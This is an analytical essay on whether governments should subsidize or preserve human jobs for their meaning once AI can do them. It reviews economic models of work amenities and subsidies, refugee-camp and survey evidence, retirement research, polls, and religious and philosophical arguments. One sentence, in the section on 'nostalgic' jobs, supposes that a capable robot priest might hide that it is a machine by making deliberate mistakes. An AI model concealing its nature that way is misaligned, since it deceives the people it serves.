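# Should policy preserve or subsidize human work for its meaning once AI can do it?

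## The question, and when economic theory would subsidize work

Paid work gives most working-age adults their income and takes up much of their time. It can also give them purpose, status, a routine and company. Economists call these non-monetary benefits "work amenities". If AI can do the work, a government can still try to keep people in jobs by subsidizing wages, hiring people itself or holding back automation. Or it can let the jobs go and give people an income that does not depend on having one. The best-known way to do that is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work or look for work. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2023) frames the choice as replacing income alone, as a UBI would, or also protecting jobs as a source of meaning, as a public job guarantee would.

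A paid job is only one kind of purposeful activity. Raising a child, coaching a youth team, learning the cello and looking after a sick parent all take effort and can give a life direction without an employer. Almost everyone agrees that people need something worthwhile to do, but supporters of paying to preserve jobs have to show that employment supplies a benefit that people would not find, or would not choose, on their own.

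The dispute is much older than AI. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that growth might solve the economic problem within a century, but he dreaded what ordinary people would do with the leisure. He thought everybody would still need some work to be contented, and proposed sharing it out in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics, writers and activists, told President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes. It asked for an adequate income for everyone as a right, with public works during the transition. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which Congress had created to study the matter, blamed unemployment on slow growth in demand. It recommended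 a minimum family income and public jobs for the long-term unemployed, with government as employer of last resort.

### Who should work when machines can

In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the commission had missed the real issue. Cars and tractors had put horses out of work while the economy kept growing, and no amount of public spending could have saved the horses' jobs. If machines did the same to people, the question would be how to divide the national income between those who own the machines and those who sell their labor.

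Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, model an economy in which machines substitute for more and more human labor and drive wages down, possibly until a machine costs less than it takes to keep a worker alive. They ask who should work and who should get what in such an economy. Their results are conditional on this happening, so they don't depend on when it does.

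They begin with one person, who values consumption and leisure. Call the share of her time that she works ℓ, the output she would produce by working all of it w, and her income from other sources T. Her welfare is u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ), where c is her consumption and c₀ is what she needs to survive. If w and T together fall short of c₀, she dies. If T alone falls short, she works because she has to. Once T is above c₀ she has a choice, and she should work only if her productivity is higher than a threshold:

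w̄ = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

The numerator is the value to her of the first bit of leisure she would give up, and the denominator is the value to her of a little more consumption. As her other income rises, extra consumption matters less to her, so the threshold rises until work is no longer worth her time.

This assumes that even the first hour of work makes her worse off, pay aside. Some standard models assume that it doesn't, and in those models everyone works at least a little, however low the wage. Korinek and Juelfs's assumption seems more realistic for a person who gets nothing from her job but pay.

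The next version of the model has many people of differing productivity and a "planner", an imaginary decision-maker who assigns work and income. The planner's goal is utilitarian: to maximize total welfare, counting everyone's equally. The planner gives everyone the same consumption, because an extra dollar does the most good to whoever has least, but assigns disproportionately more work to the most productive. As machines produce more, additional output is worth less compared with free time. The planner then begins to phase out work, starting with the least productive people, because they enjoy leisure as much as anyone does and society loses little output when they stop working. Once machines produce enough by themselves, even the most productive person should stop.

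That conflicts with welfare systems that require people with low earning power to work for their benefits. Korinek and Juelfs also acknowledge the odd consequence that the least productive people end up better off than the most productive, since they have the same income and more free time.

So far, work has been only a cost that people bear to produce output. Korinek and Juelfs then let a job carry amenities, in an amount αℓ, where α is the amount a person gets from each unit of time worked. (It can be negative if the job is dangerous or miserable.) The planner now considers both productivity and enjoyment, and the first people to stop working are those who have little of either. If a person's α is above α₀ = v′(1)/x′(0), where x is the welfare she gets from amenities, she values the experience of the first hour of work more than the hour of leisure she gives up. She should then go on working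 even if her output is worth nothing, and however rich society becomes.

One way to find out how many people are like that is to ask what payment would leave a worker indifferent between keeping her job and giving it up. A worker who gets no amenities from her job would accept less than her wage, because she would also get her time back. Someone who loves her job would want more than her wage, and a few people would not leave for any sum. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that most workers would settle for less than their wage, citing a Gallup report that nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide are not engaged in their work. The inference is loose, because a bored employee may still value her coworkers' company and the routine. Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in four countries for *What is Work For?*. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary,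 but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of it.

### Why enjoying a job is not a reason to subsidize it

In the model, the fact that some people should keep working at zero productivity doesn't imply that government should pay them to do so. Suppose a bookkeeper loves her work and has a basic income, and software drives the market wage for bookkeeping to zero. She can still do the work unpaid, and she will, because she takes her own enjoyment into account when she decides. This is already the choice the planner would make for her. A subsidy would change the behavior only of people who like bookkeeping less than she does, by paying them to give up leisure they value more than the job.

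For this to work, she needs an income from somewhere else and an employer willing to let her do the job. Because she needs the other income, the argument is consistent with decoupling but doesn't support cutting both wages and benefits. In the model, a worker who produces nothing costs an employer nothing, but a real employer has to pay for her desk and for someone to check her work.

Employers may even have a reason to automate the tasks workers enjoy. In *But I Like Doing This!*, the economist Joshua Gans models jobs made up of several tasks, in which workers can put extra time into the ones they like. An employer who pays by the hour can set a minimum for each task but can't stop workers from doing more of the pleasant ones than the firm wants, which gives the firm an additional motive to automate them. So a worker's freedom to choose enjoyable work may be narrower inside a firm than Korinek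 and Juelfs's model implies, though she can still do such work elsewhere, such as keeping the books for her choir.

In the model, a subsidy raises welfare only if people would otherwise work too little. Korinek and Juelfs give two possible reasons for this, externalities and internalities. An externality of work is a benefit or harm that one person's work brings to others without any payment for it. Colleagues make friends because they all turn up, and an economy with satisfying jobs may be politically more stable. Externalities can also be harmful. Each commuter adds to everybody's traffic, and a person who works hard to gain status lowers somebody else's. An internality is a benefit or harm of work to the worker herself that she misjudges when deciding how much to work. A lonely man may turn down a job whose routine and company would have made him happier. Another may work too much because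 he believes work is essential to his happiness, when he would be better off at home with his family.

Employers also leave these effects out of their calculations. A firm may profit by automating a job even if the surrounding town loses more than the firm saves, and the workers may gladly accept a payout that they later regret.

The size of the subsidy follows from comparing two decisions. The planner would add hours of work until the leisure lost equals the value of the output, plus the true amenities to the worker, plus the benefit to everyone else. The worker adds hours until the leisure lost equals her wage plus the amenities she *expects*. The subsidy fills the gap:

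**subsidy = [marginal benefit to others + (true marginal benefit to the worker − marginal benefit she expects)] / marginal utility of consumption**

"Marginal" means coming from one more hour of work, and the benefits to the worker here are the non-monetary ones. In Korinek and Juelfs's symbols:

s = {ᾱ·x̄′(ā) + [α·x′(a) − α̂·x′(â)]} / u′(c)

The bars mark effects that everyone shares, and the hats mark the worker's own estimates. Dividing by u′(c), the welfare she gets from one more dollar of consumption, converts welfare into money.

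Here is an example with invented numbers. An hour of a woman's work gives other people 2 units of welfare. It gives her 5 units in amenities, but she expects only 3. An additional dollar is worth half a unit to her. The right subsidy is

(2 + (5 − 3)) / 0.5 = $8 an hour.

If she judged her own benefit correctly and nobody else gained, both terms would be zero, so the subsidy would be zero no matter how much she loved the job. If she judged correctly but her work mainly lowered other people's status, harming them by 2 units an hour, the formula would give a subsidy of minus four dollars, which means the government should tax her work.

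The division matters in a rich, automated economy because an extra dollar means less to people who have plenty. If a dollar were worth a quarter of a unit to the woman in the example instead of half, the subsidy would have to be sixteen dollars an hour to have the same effect. So where work does benefit others, abundance makes it more expensive to buy those benefits with wages, though it also leaves more money to pay for them.

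The formula would be hard to apply because it gives a separate figure for each worker, and the government would have to know how far each one misjudges her own happiness. It also assumes that raising money for the subsidies does no damage. Korinek and Juelfs call this idealized setting "Panglossian" and don't offer the formula as a payment schedule, but it can be used to test arguments for subsidies. Anyone who wants to subsidize jobs for their meaning should be able to say who else benefits, or what the workers are getting wrong.

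### From the formula to policy

Many proposals for a future with little work would make people earn their basic income through public works or some other recognized contribution to society. Korinek and Juelfs group these with work requirements, wage subsidies such as the Earned Income Tax Credit (an American tax refund for low-paid workers), and hiring mandates, which would penalize a company that employs too few people relative to its profits. They argue that only an externality or an internality could justify any of these policies, and they think the case is hard to make.

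One problem is that people disagree about which work has social value. One person may value an office for the friendships formed there, while another sees mainly commuting and competition for status. If a majority writes its own view into the benefit rules, it imposes its choices on everyone else and may leave them worse off. Korinek and Juelfs also doubt that jobs are the best way to provide the social benefits of work, even where everyone agrees on what those are. A job that nobody needs done, for example, is an indirect way to relieve loneliness. They note that retirement, unlike unemployment, tends to make people happier, and infer that customs and institutions can supply much of what people get from jobs.

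Disagreement about the social value of work is a weaker objection to subsidies than it seems, since people also disagree about the value of opera and highways, and governments still pay for both. It is a strong objection to a work *requirement*, under which a person who refuses the approved activity loses her income. A wage top-up for people who want a job forces nobody to work, so the only remaining complaint is from taxpayers about the cost. The question about better alternatives is harder to answer, because a subsidy could pass the formula's test and still be a waste if a community center did the same good for less money.

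Korinek and Juelfs write that it may be desirable for policy to support jobs during a transition, for those who want them. Parents have taught their children for generations to value hard work, and it may take a new generation to be at ease without it. For now, Korinek and Juelfs would keep social insurance aimed at people with low incomes, remove its work requirements, and start a small UBI that grows automatically with the part of national income that doesn't go to labor.

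If labor becomes economically redundant in the long run, *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* favors an unconditional income and other ways of providing what work used to provide. The paper rightly calls this a conjecture, and the abstract of its National Bureau of Economic Research version says only that the planner "might" achieve more welfare that way. The claim doesn't follow from the equations, in which working is the only activity that produces the shared benefits. To show that clubs, schools or volunteering would produce them better, researchers would have to add those activities to the model and then measure them.

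### Jobs that customers want a human to do

Some paid work might survive without a subsidy. Korinek and Juelfs describe "nostalgic" jobs, such as priest, judge and lawmaker, which go to people because customers want a human, even though a machine could do the work better or more cheaply. If there were enough of these jobs, demand for human labor could keep wages above subsistence even after machines could do everything.

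They list three assumptions behind this hope. First, people must be able to tell a human from a machine, but a capable enough robot priest might hide what it was by making a few deliberate mistakes. Second, people must still prefer the human when the machine's record is as good or better, which is a lot to expect of a defendant who could have a fairer judge or a passenger who could have a safer driver. Third, people must have enough income, from labor and capital together, to pay for one another's services.

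A law requiring machines to identify themselves would help customers tell them from humans. The preference for humans can't be legislated in the same way, and it probably varies a great deal between services such as funerals and tax preparation. Nostalgic jobs also depend on customers' incomes, which links them to decoupling. Where most people own little capital and earn little, a basic income would let them hire a human musician or nurse. Paying people whether or not they work could therefore keep some of them employed in jobs that customers want done by a person.

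### Objections to the model

Charoenwong, in *Discussion of "Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work"*, asks whether a utilitarian view is appropriate here and remarks that several of the original paper's prescriptions follow "by power of assumption". If robots are assumed to be much better at everything, it follows that people shouldn't work and that taxes must come from something other than labor.

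Korinek and Juelfs partly answer this by also solving the problem for a planner who cares more about some people than others. That planner also phases out all human work once machines produce enough, though the favored people consume more and work less along the way. Using a standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, they calculate that the gap in the United States between people near the top and near the bottom of the consumption scale would be right only for a planner who gave those near the top sixteen times the weight. So their case for equal incomes depends on strict utilitarianism, but work eventually ends for people who don't enjoy it even without that assumption.

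Still, every version of the planner counts only welfare. Someone who thinks that able adults owe their neighbors a contribution, or that people deserve what they earn and not what they are given, will not accept the result. The subsidy test withstands this objection better than the rest of the analysis, because people who aren't utilitarians can also think it matters whether a job benefits anyone beyond the person who chose it.

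Charoenwong also objects that the basic model takes income from machines as given. Owners may not build the machines if they expect heavy taxes. A jobs subsidy and a basic income both face this problem, but a basic income needs far more revenue because it goes to everyone. When Korinek and Juelfs wrote, a UBI of 1,000 dollars a month for every American would have taken almost all federal revenue.

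A deeper problem is that enjoyment, α, is fixed in the model for a given person and job, so machines can take away her wage without changing it. Gans (2026) drops that assumption in *Replaceable but Employed*. In his model, workers care about producing something useful and about the difference their own performance makes. Once a machine can do the task, the product is as useful as before, but the worker's contribution matters less because the work would get done without her. This happens even if her employer never uses the machine.

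If wages adjust, employers bear the loss, because they must pay more to fill a job that has become less rewarding. A machine that couldn't compete with the original job may then be cheap enough to replace it. If existing contracts keep wages fixed, current employees bear the loss, up to the point where the job is no better than their alternatives. The machine's developer prices it against human labor that the invention has made more expensive. Invention can therefore be profitable even when it lowers welfare, and developers have an additional reason to target tasks whose meaning a machine would destroy. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Gans called this a "meaning externality" and noted that a developer may gain just by demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it to anyone.

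These theoretical results don't measure how much meaning people lose when they learn that software could do their job. But they weaken Korinek and Juelfs's most striking case, the person who should keep working even though her output is worth nothing. Her α doesn't change if she loves the company and the routine, but if she loves being needed, a machine that can do her job may push it below the threshold, and then she should stop working.

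A subsidy would not restore a worker's feeling that the result depends on him, because he would still know that a machine could do the work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a technician gets 5 units of welfare from the experience of an hour's work, 3 of them from knowing that the result depends on him. A company then demonstrates a machine that does the same task, and his 5 units fall to 2. He judges his new benefit correctly, and nobody else gains from his working, so the formula gives a subsidy of zero, although he has lost more than half of what he valued in the job besides the pay. The uncompensated loss comes from the invention, and by the usual logic of externalities any corrective charge would fall on the developer.

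## Whether people can get the benefits of a job without one

A jobs subsidy is hard to justify if people could get the same benefits from an income and free time. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda doubted that they could. In the 1930s she and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian town where the Depression had wiped out most jobs. A woman who had lost her factory job told them she missed more than the wage and felt only half alive shut in at home by herself.

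In 1981 Marie Jahoda distinguished pay, the "manifest" benefit of a job, from five "latent" benefits that people get without looking for them: a structure to the day, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in goals larger than their own. She thought that losing these latent benefits caused most of the distress of unemployment. David Fryer replied in 1986 that lost income causes most of the harm, because people without money can't plan ahead and lose control over their lives. If Fryer is right, a secure income would prevent most of that harm.

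*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without jobs, concludes that losing income and losing the other benefits of a job each explain part of why unemployed people have lower wellbeing. It cites a study of unemployed Australians in which financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, while social contact and regular activity did not. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't rule out that being unhappy makes people feel poorer and less respected.

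### Paying people to work and paying them anyway

The effect of a job is hard to separate from the effect of its pay, because people usually get both or neither. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, a study in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh, where refugees have no legal right to work and spend much of the day idle. They randomly assigned 745 adults to three groups for eight weeks. People in the work group walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what their neighbors were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average, and paid 450 taka a week (about $5.30). The cash group got the same 450 taka just for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and a control group got 50 taka for the survey.

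The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index. The work group scored 0.21 units higher than the control group, while the cash group scored 0.06 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People in the work group also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, although the job required neither reading nor math.

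Much of the benefit seems to have come from how people saw themselves at home. Men who worked ranked their value to their families higher, while men who got only cash ranked theirs somewhat lower. Women's rankings rose in both groups. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that meeting people or serving the community explained the gain, but their experiment did not vary those features of the job. Since the benefit went mainly to the workers themselves, it is weak evidence of an externality.

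It does little to show an internality either, because the workers knew what they were getting. At the end, the researchers offered them one more week of work at various wages, including zero. About seven in ten would work for nothing, and just over half would turn down money to do so. These rounded figures are safer than the one in the published abstract by Hussam and colleagues, which puts the share willing to give up cash payments and work for free at 66 percent. In the introduction to their working paper, 69 percent would work the week for nothing, and 77 percent of those would do so even if they could earn 200 taka for an easier task, which makes about 53 percent overall. A later section gives 70 and 55 percent. The 66 percent matches neither share, and it was already in the abstract of a 2021 version.

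Someone willing to work for nothing needs a job offer rather than a subsidy to persuade her. These workers had already done the job for eight weeks, so someone who has never tried a job could still underestimate its value. But refugees in the camps who hadn't had that trial regularly asked for work, or just for something to keep their hands busy.

Hussam and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and warn against applying it to other settings. The participants were poor and displaced, and 78 percent of them screened as depressed. The job was part-time, clerical and free of harsh supervision. The alternative was cash and very little to do, whereas people in a rich country without much work would have colleges, sports clubs and choirs. If the result does carry over, though, it suggests that a little work can be enough, since the job took about seven and a half hours a week, half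 of the 15 hours Keynes predicted for his grandchildren's generation.

### Losing a job and choosing to leave one

Losing a job can seriously harm people's health. Chan and colleagues cite research on plant closures in Denmark, where workers' risk of death was 79 percent higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11 percent higher twenty years later. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so benefits clearly didn't prevent the harm, though they may well reduce it. In another study, plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets but also different attitudes to work.

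People become less satisfied with their lives as a whole when they are unemployed. But some research finds that their average mood over the day is about the same as that of people with jobs, because they spend more time on leisure and most people don't much enjoy working.

In large American surveys, more than 90 percent of retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people into retirement found that life satisfaction hardly changed for about 70 percent of them, fell and then recovered for a quarter, and rose for the rest. But between 20 and 30 percent of retirees say they were forced out, for example by poor health or a layoff, and they do markedly worse than those who chose to retire, even when researchers adjust for health and income. Among mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with those who had a job for the money and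 would rather have been at home.

Korinek and Juelfs's point about happy retirees therefore applies mainly to people who chose to retire, and less to an accountant who loses her job to software at 45. But choice itself may matter less than these comparisons suggest, because people who retire by choice are more likely to have planned how to use their time, and adjusting for income doesn't remove that difference.

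In a German study, people who went straight from unemployment into retirement became significantly more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine stayed essentially the same. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 percent when people passed the early retirement age, again without much change in benefits or social life. Retirement gave them an acceptable reason for not working, but no more structure, company or money.

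Other findings fit this explanation. A meta-analysis of 29 studies found that unemployment does more damage in countries with a stronger "norm to work", the expectation that able adults should have a job. In Britain, unemployment hurts less when a person's partner is also out of work, or when many people of the same sex in the region are.

So part of the harm comes from the shame of being without a job when others have one, and that part might shrink if AI left most people without one. This is also a reason not to subsidize jobs, because a subsidy that keeps most adults employed may prolong the shame for those who still can't find work. In the subsidy formula, this would count as a harm that each job does to others. But some evidence suggests that widespread job loss can make the harm worse. In the Danish study, job loss raised mortality more where local unemployment was high, and people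 with jobs can become less happy when those around them lose theirs, perhaps because they fear being next. Chan and colleagues also expect the norm to survive for a long time if AI replaces some occupations but not others.

### Volunteering, hobbies and company

Older adults who volunteer tend to have better health, more purpose and higher life satisfaction. The benefits appear at about one hour a week, and more than two hours adds little. They are larger when people vary what they do and feel appreciated. Hobbies, clubs and occasionally looking after grandchildren are also associated with better mental health, but being a grandchild's main carer can be a strain. Much of this research follows people who chose their own activities, and people who are already healthy and outgoing are more likely to volunteer. It is also mostly about people past working age, who aren't expected to have a job.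 A 35-year-old volunteer might gain structure and purpose but still be uncomfortable telling people she doesn't have a job.

Researchers who compared countries with different pension rules found that early retirement causes significant drops in cognitive ability, and later studies confirmed this in the United States and Britain. Few people would notice such a slow decline or consider it when deciding when to retire, so it is a better candidate for an internality (a harm to themselves that people fail to take into account) than the loss of purpose or company. It might justify some help for older people who want to keep working, unless volunteering and evening classes protect the mind equally well for less money. Studies of older adults link both volunteering and the arts to better cognition.

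Social contact is the benefit for which a job seems least necessary. In cross-national European studies, unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, and in some cases they are more likely than employed people to be among the most sociable. When they drop out of clubs and outings, it seems to be mainly because they can't afford them. Chan and colleagues conclude that social connection isn't an independent benefit of work. Similarly, in the Rohingya experiment, work added only about half a conversation a day compared with cash, and that difference could be due to chance.

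This undercuts the most familiar externality claimed for work, friendship among colleagues. If poverty is what isolates people, an income would help them more than a job subsidy. But unemployed people tend to socialize with each other, so people can have as many friends as before while the ties between those with and without jobs disappear. That could be a loss to a town even if no one in it is lonely.

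The evidence Chan and colleagues reviewed shows that an income won't protect someone who wanted to keep her job and lives among people who think she should have one. This is weaker than their conclusion that purely material measures such as UBI are "valuable but highly insufficient". They left out studies of basic income, and the retirees in their review, who come closest to living on an income with no duty to work, are mostly doing well.

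### What people would accept to give up their jobs

In American and Swedish studies, between 85 and 89 percent of lottery winners kept working, which suggests that most people want to work. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which wouldn't support a 35-year-old for life, but in one of the American studies it was $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners used the money to take unpaid leave or work shorter hours.

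The workers in Jacobs's survey seem far more eager to leave. He asked what share of their salary they would accept as a guaranteed income if they quit their jobs, starting at 60 percent and rising in steps of ten points to 120 percent. A little over half would quit for 80 percent or less, and about three quarters for 100 percent or less. The remaining quarter would not quit for their full salary, including the fifth of all respondents who refused every offer.

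The two results can be reconciled because lottery winners who keep working have both the prize and the wage, whereas Jacobs's respondents had to give up the wage to get the guaranteed income. People could also keep a UBI while working, so the lottery winners are the better guide to how many would stop working if they received one and jobs were still available. Jacobs's question better measures how many people value their job, apart from the pay, more than the time it takes up. By that measure they are a minority, as Korinek and Juelfs supposed.

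Jacobs also sorted workers by what they said mattered most in a job, then asked how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income. They could choose several answers.

| What matters most | Share of workers sorted | Median demand among those who accepted an offer | Refused even 120% | What they would do instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work itself | 33% | 80% of salary | 23% | 57% would volunteer or care for someone |
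| Pay and benefits | 26% | 70% | 14% | 79% would choose leisure or travel |
| Community at work | 23% | 70% | 17% | 51% would volunteer or care for someone |
| Status | 17% | 60% | 17% | 55% would look for paid work or start a business |

Counting the people who refused every offer raises each median by ten points. The lowest offer was 60 percent, and some workers would probably have accepted less, especially in the status group.

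After adjusting for income, occupation and other characteristics, Jacobs estimates that people who care most about the work itself want 2 to 6 percent of their salary more than people who care most about pay. On an American salary of $60,000, that is roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year, which is not much for the meaning of one's work. One in seven of those who care most about pay also refused 120 percent, so people don't always refuse because they love their jobs. Some may have doubted that the income would last. Others may have expected raises, though Jacobs finds that workers under 30, who have the most raises ahead of them, asked for the least.

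The status group's low price makes sense because many of them would use the money as a cushion while they looked for a more impressive job. That plan depends on paid work still being available, and so do the plans of nearly half of the workers who care most about community or the work itself. People who would volunteer or look after someone are less exposed to AI in this respect, since they don't need an employer.

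Jacobs's data also bear on Gans's argument that a machine can spoil a job just by being able to do it. Workers who think AI is likely to replace them would leave for a smaller guarantee, and the effect is stronger among those who care about the work itself than among those who care about pay, as Gans's model would predict. But the effect is at least as strong among workers who care most about their colleagues, whose company is no worse because a machine can do the job. A simpler explanation is that people who expect to be fired will settle for less.

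All of these choices were hypothetical. The Indian respondents were recruited online, and 77 percent of them had degrees. Nearly 29 percent of them refused every offer, compared with 16 to 18 percent in Britain, Denmark and the United States, so the overall figure of a fifth is somewhat high for the three richer countries. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the survey, so a company developing AI has backed both this research and Chan and colleagues' review. Neither obviously promotes the company's products, since both warn that money alone may not make up for lost jobs.

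### What the public believes

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Sixty-seven percent said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Even among young people and non-voters, who liked the idea most, fewer than 30 percent thought it would be good to be free to pursue their own interests instead. Ramamurti published the poll in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* in December 2025, and Chan and colleagues open their review with the 67 percent figure.

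Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) reported that 54 percent of respondents wanted government to make sure there were new jobs for people displaced by AI, while 17 percent preferred direct income support. The think tank ITIF, in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), called the report a Democratic Party messaging document because it ends by comparing how much different messages raise support for Democrats. The poll's wording does favor jobs, since one option promised "good-paying jobs" and the other only enough money to meet basic needs.

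Elon University's polls, which don't depend on Blue Rose, give similar results about people's sense of purpose. In Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), people had to choose between two statements, and 64 percent agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, while 36 percent agreed that it would free us to find more purpose. In a later Elon survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), 70 percent of workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. 81 percent said the same about their role in their family, which is where the Rohingya men seem to have gained most.

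Most people expect AI to destroy jobs, but fewer worry about their own. In the later Elon survey, 83 percent of Americans expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (King's College London, 2026) puts the British figure at six in ten. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the Americans surveyed thought AI would help the economy grow without adding jobs. Yet *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27 percent of American workers told Gallup they worried about technology making their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

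There may be a similar gap in what people believe about purpose. Two thirds of Americans say that people need jobs, but about three quarters of the workers in Jacobs's four countries would give up their own job if they got the same money without it. Some of them would find another job. Others may think, as Keynes did, that ordinary people can't be trusted with leisure. The polls are better evidence that people are expected to work than of what happens to people without jobs, and a jobless man will find it harder to keep his dignity if his neighbors all think it requires a job.

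## Moral, religious and political arguments about preserving work

Measures of wellbeing can't settle whether people need jobs for their dignity. Someone may believe that an able adult ought to be useful to others even if he would be just as happy at home. To get from that belief to a policy of keeping people in jobs that AI could do, he needs four premises:

1. A meaningful life requires contributing something that other people need.
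2. For most people, a paid job is the main way to contribute.
3. The state may promote this good even when people would choose something else.
4. A job still counts as a contribution if it exists only because the state holds machines back.

### Being needed

Catholic teaching comes close to the idea that people must contribute, but it locates the value of work in the person who does it. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), an encyclical (a letter in which a pope sets out doctrine), John Paul II distinguishes work in the objective sense, which is what people do to the world and what they make, from crops to microprocessors, from work in the subjective sense, which is the activity of a person who plans, decides and develops by working. He puts the subjective sense first, writing in a passage that Humanum Review reprinted as *Neither Cog, Nor Instrument* that work is "for man" and not man "for work".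 One job may have a more valuable product than another, but the dignity of both comes from the person doing them.

This view is harder for AI to undermine than the claim that people must be needed. A machine that builds a better chair doesn't change what making a chair does for the carpenter. John Paul II holds that only human beings work, so a machine's output could never replace what he values most. But he worries that technology, normally the worker's ally, can become almost an enemy when it takes away the worker's job, satisfaction or responsibility.

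John Paul II defines work broadly enough to include a mother teaching her son to read, so the distinction on its own supports giving people something worth doing, not necessarily a job. Later in the encyclical, he calls unemployment an evil and wants suitable employment for everyone capable of it, but he also treats benefits for the unemployed as a moral duty.

In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo XIV condemns an "anti-human vision" in which a full life means having more, and he defends the value of work, the dignity of workers and fair pay. Catholic Stand's review, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, objects that these categories date from 1891, when Leo XIII wrote about industrial labor, and from 1981. They presuppose that human work normally takes place in paid employment, which AI calls into question. But the Church has the beginnings of an answer in John Paul II's wider definition of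 work, under which work could continue without wages.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would be left for people to do if technology could do everything. Besides losing their jobs, people would have much less reason to exercise if a pill made them just as healthy, or to study if a device could put the knowledge in their heads. Bostrom thinks they could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also adopt goals that require their own effort. For example, a golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with her own strokes, so a robot can't do it for her.

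Other purposes would come from people's ties to one another. If a woman wants her brother to sing at her wedding, no machine can take his place, however well it sings. People could therefore still contribute after full automation, but mostly to those they know, and rarely as a job.

The philosopher John Danaher doesn't think a good life requires being needed. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he defends a "virtual utopia", where people devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits, some of them in computer-generated worlds. He borrows Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Players can develop skill, care about doing something well and make friends, even though nobody depends on the result. Chess is some evidence for this, because people still devote their lives to it even though computers have beaten the best humans since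 the 1990s. But chess players live in a society where other people are needed as doctors and plumbers, so chess can't show that games would be enough for everyone.

People may not be able to turn to art and research for meaning either. *All Play and No Work?* considers the possibility that AI will take over work that people value for its own sake. If a machine can do a philosopher's research more efficiently, her own efforts may come to seem pointless, and that would be harder to remedy than the loss of a tedious job. Danaher partly shares this worry, because he thinks AI could cut people off from moral and intellectual achievement.

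Disabled people who can't work pose a different problem for the claim that people must contribute. People's Policy Project's *Only 1 in 3 Americans Work Full Time* (2018), from a left-wing think tank, argues that if dignity depends on work, these people can't have it. Limiting the rule to those who are able to work doesn't solve the problem. Ability matters to whether we should expect someone to work, but if a life without work lacks something essential, it does so whatever the reason for not working.

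A defender of work can reply that a man too ill for a job still contributes as a friend, a father or a voter. That seems right. But as more activities count as contributing, it becomes easier to believe that everyone needs to contribute, and that belief gives less support to paid jobs in particular.

### Why it should be a job

Oren Cass, an American conservative who founded the think tank American Compass, argues in *The Once and Future Worker* (2018) that economic policy has focused too much on cheap goods. He says its main aim should be a labor market in which people of varied abilities can support families and contribute to their communities. He opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would make work optional and turn the government into the provider.

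The standard example is a janitor who supports his family. *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment* (Cordasco and Véliz, 2025) quotes the political scientist Charles Murray, who thinks the janitor should take deep satisfaction in what he does and that his community should praise him for it. The philosopher John Tomasi adds that the janitor loses this standing if his children would be well provided for even if he didn't work.

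Murray proposed in 2006 that the government give every American adult $10,000 a year in place of existing benefits, so he evidently didn't think the janitor's pride ruled out a basic income. A small basic income would still leave the janitor's wage making a large difference to how his family lives. The argument counts against a generous basic income, but it counts just as much against abundance, because if AI made food, housing and medicine almost free, his children wouldn't depend on his wages, whatever the government did.

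Danaher denies that jobs deserve this special place. He calls paid work "structurally bad" because it typically subjects people to hierarchies, limits their autonomy and takes over the rest of their lives. A worker can't escape these features just by finding a nicer boss. He also argues that hobbies and voluntary activities already let people achieve excellence, gain status, find community and contribute to society, and that people would do these things more often if they didn't have to earn a living.

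Post-work writers on the left make a political version of this argument. In *The Problem with Work* (2011), the political theorist Kathi Weeks criticizes the work ethic for leading people to accept long hours and bad jobs, and calls for a basic income and a shorter working week. In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams make the same two demands and also call for automating as much work as possible and weakening the work ethic. Cass objects to a UBI because it makes work optional, which is why these writers support it.

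The problems with jobs are a reason to improve them as well as to abolish them, so Danaher and the post-work left need to show that unpaid activities would do better. History does suggest that working for an employer isn't the only possible arrangement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*, self-employment has arguably been the main form of work for most of human history, and more than half of workers in Africa and South Asia are still self-employed. But a self-employed farmer still grows food that people need, and AI could make him redundant too.

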